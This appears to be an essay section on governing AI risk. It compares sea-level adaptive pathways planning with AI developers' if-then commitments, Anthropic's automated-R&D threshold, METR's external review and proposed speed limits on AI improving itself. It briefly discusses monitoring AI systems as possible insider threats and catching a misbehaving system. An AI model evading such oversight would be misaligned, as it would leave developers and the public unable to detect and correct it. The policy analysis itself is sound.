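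Minimax regret therefore depends on comparing two bad outcomes, and the possibility of extinction makes that comparison harder. If the severe future means extinction and its losses are 100 times larger, minimax regret clearly favors strict rules. An opponent can reply that a slowdown might let a reckless government take the lead and build an AI that kills everyone. Minimax regret offers no way to treat one of these scenarios as less likely than the other, a problem similar to the one Rendall found with Pascal's wager.

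A better use of the method is to ask what someone would have to believe to prefer a slowdown, as RAND did for terrorism insurance. A simple version assumes that only the benign, severe and backfire futures are possible. With the original losses, strict rules then do better on average than moderate ones only if the severe future is at least 37.5 percentage points more likely than the backfire future, which few people believe.

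If the losses in the severe future are 100 times larger, strict rules that can't backfire are justified when that future has at least a 0.6% chance of happening. The threshold rises to 1.4% if the rules have a 50% chance of backfiring. Someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% should oppose the slowdown in both cases, while someone who believes the experts' 3% should support it. The example's numbers are invented, but as with the break-even probability, the answer depends on how likely the disaster is, how much a slowdown would help and how much risk it would add. Robust decision making can identify those quantities but can't estimate them.

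The method is most useful for redesigning a disputed policy so that its results depend less on which future occurs. Suppose a government adopts strict rules but drops them if other countries refuse to join. The losses might then be 20 units in the benign future, 23 in the harmful one, 30 in the severe one and 45 if the rules start to backfire. Even with the backfire future included, the largest regret is 20, lower than the 25 for moderate rules. This kind of slowdown could reasonably count as robust, provided the government notices the backfire early enough to change course and is willing to do so.

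## Whether plans with preset triggers suit AI risk

A government that plans to drop its AI rules if they backfire should decide in advance what would count as backfiring, or it will have to argue about it during a crisis. Sea-level planners have a method for this called adaptive pathways. AI companies have adopted a similar idea, if-then commitments, with mixed results so far.

### Adaptive pathways

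The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues set out the method in 2013 in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, using the Rhine delta as their example. In outline, planners do the following:

- List the actions that could meet the goal, such as raising dikes or building a barrier.
- Find the conditions under which each action would stop working.
- Work out which actions can follow which, and avoid early steps that would rule out useful later ones.
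- Start with one action and fix a trigger for the next, early enough to finish the switch in time.
- Monitor the conditions, and switch when they reach the trigger.

The second step lets people plan without agreeing on a forecast. An engineer can work out that a wall will fail after 60 cm of sea-level rise without knowing when the sea will rise that far. The wall would last 120 years at half a centimetre of rise a year, or 60 years at a centimetre a year. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still build the same wall today and agree on what should follow it.

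### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates, has protected London from storm surges since 1982. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century. The agency planned for about 90 cm of sea-level rise but also tested its options against extreme water levels up to 2.7 metres higher than today's. If the sea rises faster than expected, planners can bring later steps forward or replace them with larger ones, such as a new barrier.

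The agency tracks ten indicators, including average sea level, storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

The indicators still need interpretation. Engineers treat about 50 closures a year as the Thames Barrier's limit, because they need time between closures for maintenance. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. Reaching the limit didn't commit London to a new barrier, because one wet winter is weak evidence about the long-run trend.

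Under the original plan, the government would decide around 2050 how to defend London at the end of the century and have those defences working by 2070. After its ten-year review, the agency brought the decision forward to 2040. It also plans to raise the river walls upstream of the barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than before.

London's new defences would take thirty years from decision to completion. In that time the sea would rise only 15 cm at half a centimetre a year, or 30 cm at a centimetre a year, so the government has to decide while the sea is still 15 to 30 cm below the level the old defences can't handle. A cautious planner can use the larger figure. If the sea then rises slowly, London gets its new defences a few decades early, which wastes money but doesn't cause flooding.

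### If-then commitments and the timing condition

An if-then commitment uses a dangerous capability as its trigger, where a climate plan might use sea level. A developer names the capability threshold (the "if") and the safeguards it will put in place when that threshold is crossed (the "then"). As Mengesha and colleagues point out, nobody has to predict when that will happen. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have policies of this kind. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits them with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers.

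At least one of these triggers has worked roughly as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It released the model with stricter safeguards instead of waiting for proof.

For a trigger to prevent harm, a timing condition has to hold:

time to detect + time to decide + time to implement < time from trigger to harm

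AI developers have a big advantage in implementation, because they can restrict a model within hours. But the time from trigger to harm may also be much shorter than it is for floods. GO-Science reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time, as METR measures it, rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The yearly growth works out like this:

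- Twelve hours is 720 minutes, and 720/4 is a 180-fold increase.
- The increase took 23 months.
- Over 12 months, the same pace gives 180^(12/23), or about a 15-fold increase.

In a year, the sea rises by about half a centimetre, while the length of tasks AI can do grows 15-fold. These figures have different units, so it is more useful to compare how much of the safety margin a year uses up. If London's defences had 90 cm to spare, a year at the current rate would use about 0.6% of it. If serious danger from AI started when a system could do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, 15-fold annual growth from 12 hours would reach that point in about 23 months. A year's delay would therefore use up more than half the margin.

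The 2,000-hour figure is invented, because nobody knows what task length, if any, would make AI dangerous. GO-Science cautions that these results don't imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. Growth during the 23 months was also unusually fast. The average since 2019 is a doubling every seven months, or only 3.3-fold growth a year, and at that pace the same margin would last more than four years. The half-centimetre understates the harm from delaying emissions cuts, since the extra carbon dioxide keeps the sea rising for centuries.

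Even so, fast growth means that AI triggers have to be set a long way below the danger. The table shows by how much task length grows while people respond:

| Time needed to respond | Growth at the average pace since 2019 | Growth at the 2024–26 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 15-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 225-fold |

If a safeguard needs a new law that takes two years to pass, the trigger has to be set at between 1/11 and 1/225 of the dangerous level, depending on how fast AI advances. For London, the equivalent uncertainty is only a factor of two. Triggers therefore suit AI safeguards that take weeks to put in place much better than those that take years. Governments can shorten the delay by passing the law in advance and leaving only the decision to activate it for later.

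### Anthropic's thresholds

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own. It argued, roughly, that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Its current policy separates what the company will do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

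The argument is reasonable, but the change removed the most forceful action that a trigger could set off.

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research. Zinner describes two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of ordinary progress in one. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

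Counting expected progress helps meet the timing condition, because the research behind an acceleration is already months old by the time benchmark scores show it. London's flood planners also use projections rather than waiting for water to overtop the walls.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

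In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

On 26 October Anthropic warned, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner could find no separate announcement.

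The public therefore learned in November that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR's review came out 113 days after 15 July, and at the 2024–26 pace, AI task length would have grown 2.3-fold in that time. No disaster followed, which is consistent with METR's view that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But detecting and disclosing a possible crossing took almost four months, and a trigger set closer to the danger would have left no time to respond.

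The actions that follow the threshold are also fairly mild. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. These measures could catch a misbehaving system, but none necessarily slows research. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. An adaptive plan should settle those implications before the threshold is met.

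### Measuring whether AI has crossed a threshold

METR's outside assessment that month shows how hard this threshold is to measure, even with good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

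METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated what its models could do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

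After almost three months inside the company, METR couldn't establish whether the pace was above or below two. A tide gauge, by contrast, can measure a year's average sea level to within a centimetre or so, and anyone can look up the result.

Outsiders can check even less. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it needed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real concern, since publishing methods for faster AI research would bring the danger closer. METR could still share its broad conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. But Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind Anthropic's announcement. Basing a trigger on expected progress gives people more time to act, but here it also meant that the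 public could not verify the trigger.

Outside review is useful even with these limits. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Its objections included the small sample in a staff survey and an argument that didn't account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. By August, Anthropic had updated the threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Revising a threshold isn't suspicious in itself, since the Environment Agency revised its dates too, but outsiders need enough information to tell whether a revision makes the plan stricter or looser.

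Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If each normally contributes half and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
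- Better software requires both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
- Good ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, which pushes the figure up further, to perhaps 10.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. If she is right and the effect compounds, the time between trigger and harm would shrink once the trigger is reached, and the timing condition would be harder to meet than past trends imply. If a shortage of computing power slows research, there may be much more time.

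Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people in Washington, many of whom thought ordinary benchmarks were poorly suited to policy. The federation suggests thresholds based on what AI can do in practice, such as automating research and development. Anthropic's threshold is of this kind. It is closer to what people are worried about than an exam score is, but it has proved very hard to measure.

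### A wait of 60 to 90 days

A simpler trigger would avoid some of these problems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

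Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on better AI. The limit's trigger is the end of a training run, which has a date, so nobody has to estimate whether research has sped up 1.9-fold or 2.1-fold. The wait also leaves time to test the model. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, although testing one model might be quicker than assessing a whole company's research.

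Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The pledge covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", so the company has some discretion over when to apply it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. These are small steps, but Anthropic took them without requiring rivals to do the same, which it had not promised to do when it made its February change.

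Critics think even the longer wait is far too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei, in his September essay, wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but this explanation is convincing without it.

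Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h, when the car should stop. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, which Häggström considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 12 weeks.

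Amodei rejects calls for a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He thinks companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is also an if-then commitment, but his wording doesn't include an observable condition that would trigger it.

### Who decides, and what rivals do

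The Environment Agency doesn't make money if London delays a new barrier. Ministers may still want to delay because barriers are expensive, but the public can see the tide records and object. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, judges whether it has met them, chooses what to do next and can withhold most of the evidence. Even if everyone there acts in good faith, it is hard for a company whose income depends on better models to make these decisions impartially.

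Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to harmonise, verify and enforce companies' commitments. Thresholds now differ between developers, and no one can reliably confirm whether a developer has crossed one. Mengesha's other paper proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans. Some of them might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The embedded evaluators and audits that Amodei supports would move part of the decision outside the company, if a regulator could act on what they found.

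Rivals are a bigger difficulty, because an AI company that slows down may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, whereas the sea doesn't rise faster in London when Rotterdam postpones its defences. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy had allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Such a clause keeps a careful company from being put at a disadvantage by its care, but it also means that one careless developer can lead others to weaken their safeguards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would do little pacing alone and expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

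Emissions cuts, unlike flood defences, have the same problem because each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to prevent a shared disaster. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Anyone who rejects AI limits because rivals might ignore them should explain why the same objection doesn't defeat emissions targets. One possible answer is that a country that cuts emissions alone still reduces warming a little, while an AI company that stops alone may let someone more reckless take the lead.

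A domestic law would constrain rivals in the same country but not those abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research quickly and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail. Amodei expects shorter, mostly domestic measures to achieve more than Lifland does. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, and no choice of trigger can settle that disagreement.

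### Acting before the measurement is certain

Since some AI thresholds are hard to measure, a plan has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. METR's range, read loosely as a probability, implies about a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace has at least doubled. Under the rule used for Claude Opus 4, safeguards apply unless the evidence clearly shows that the threshold hasn't been reached, so they would have applied from August. If the plan instead required clear evidence that the pace was above the threshold, METR's figures still wouldn't trigger the safeguards.

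Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. A sensible plan would use several triggers and require less certainty for less disruptive safeguards. A 10% chance of having crossed the threshold might be enough for a two-week wait and extra monitoring, while a halt lasting years should need a much higher probability and some evidence that the next systems would be dangerous. London's planners already make a similar distinction. They want to keep land free for future flood defences now, decades before anyone has to decide whether to build them.
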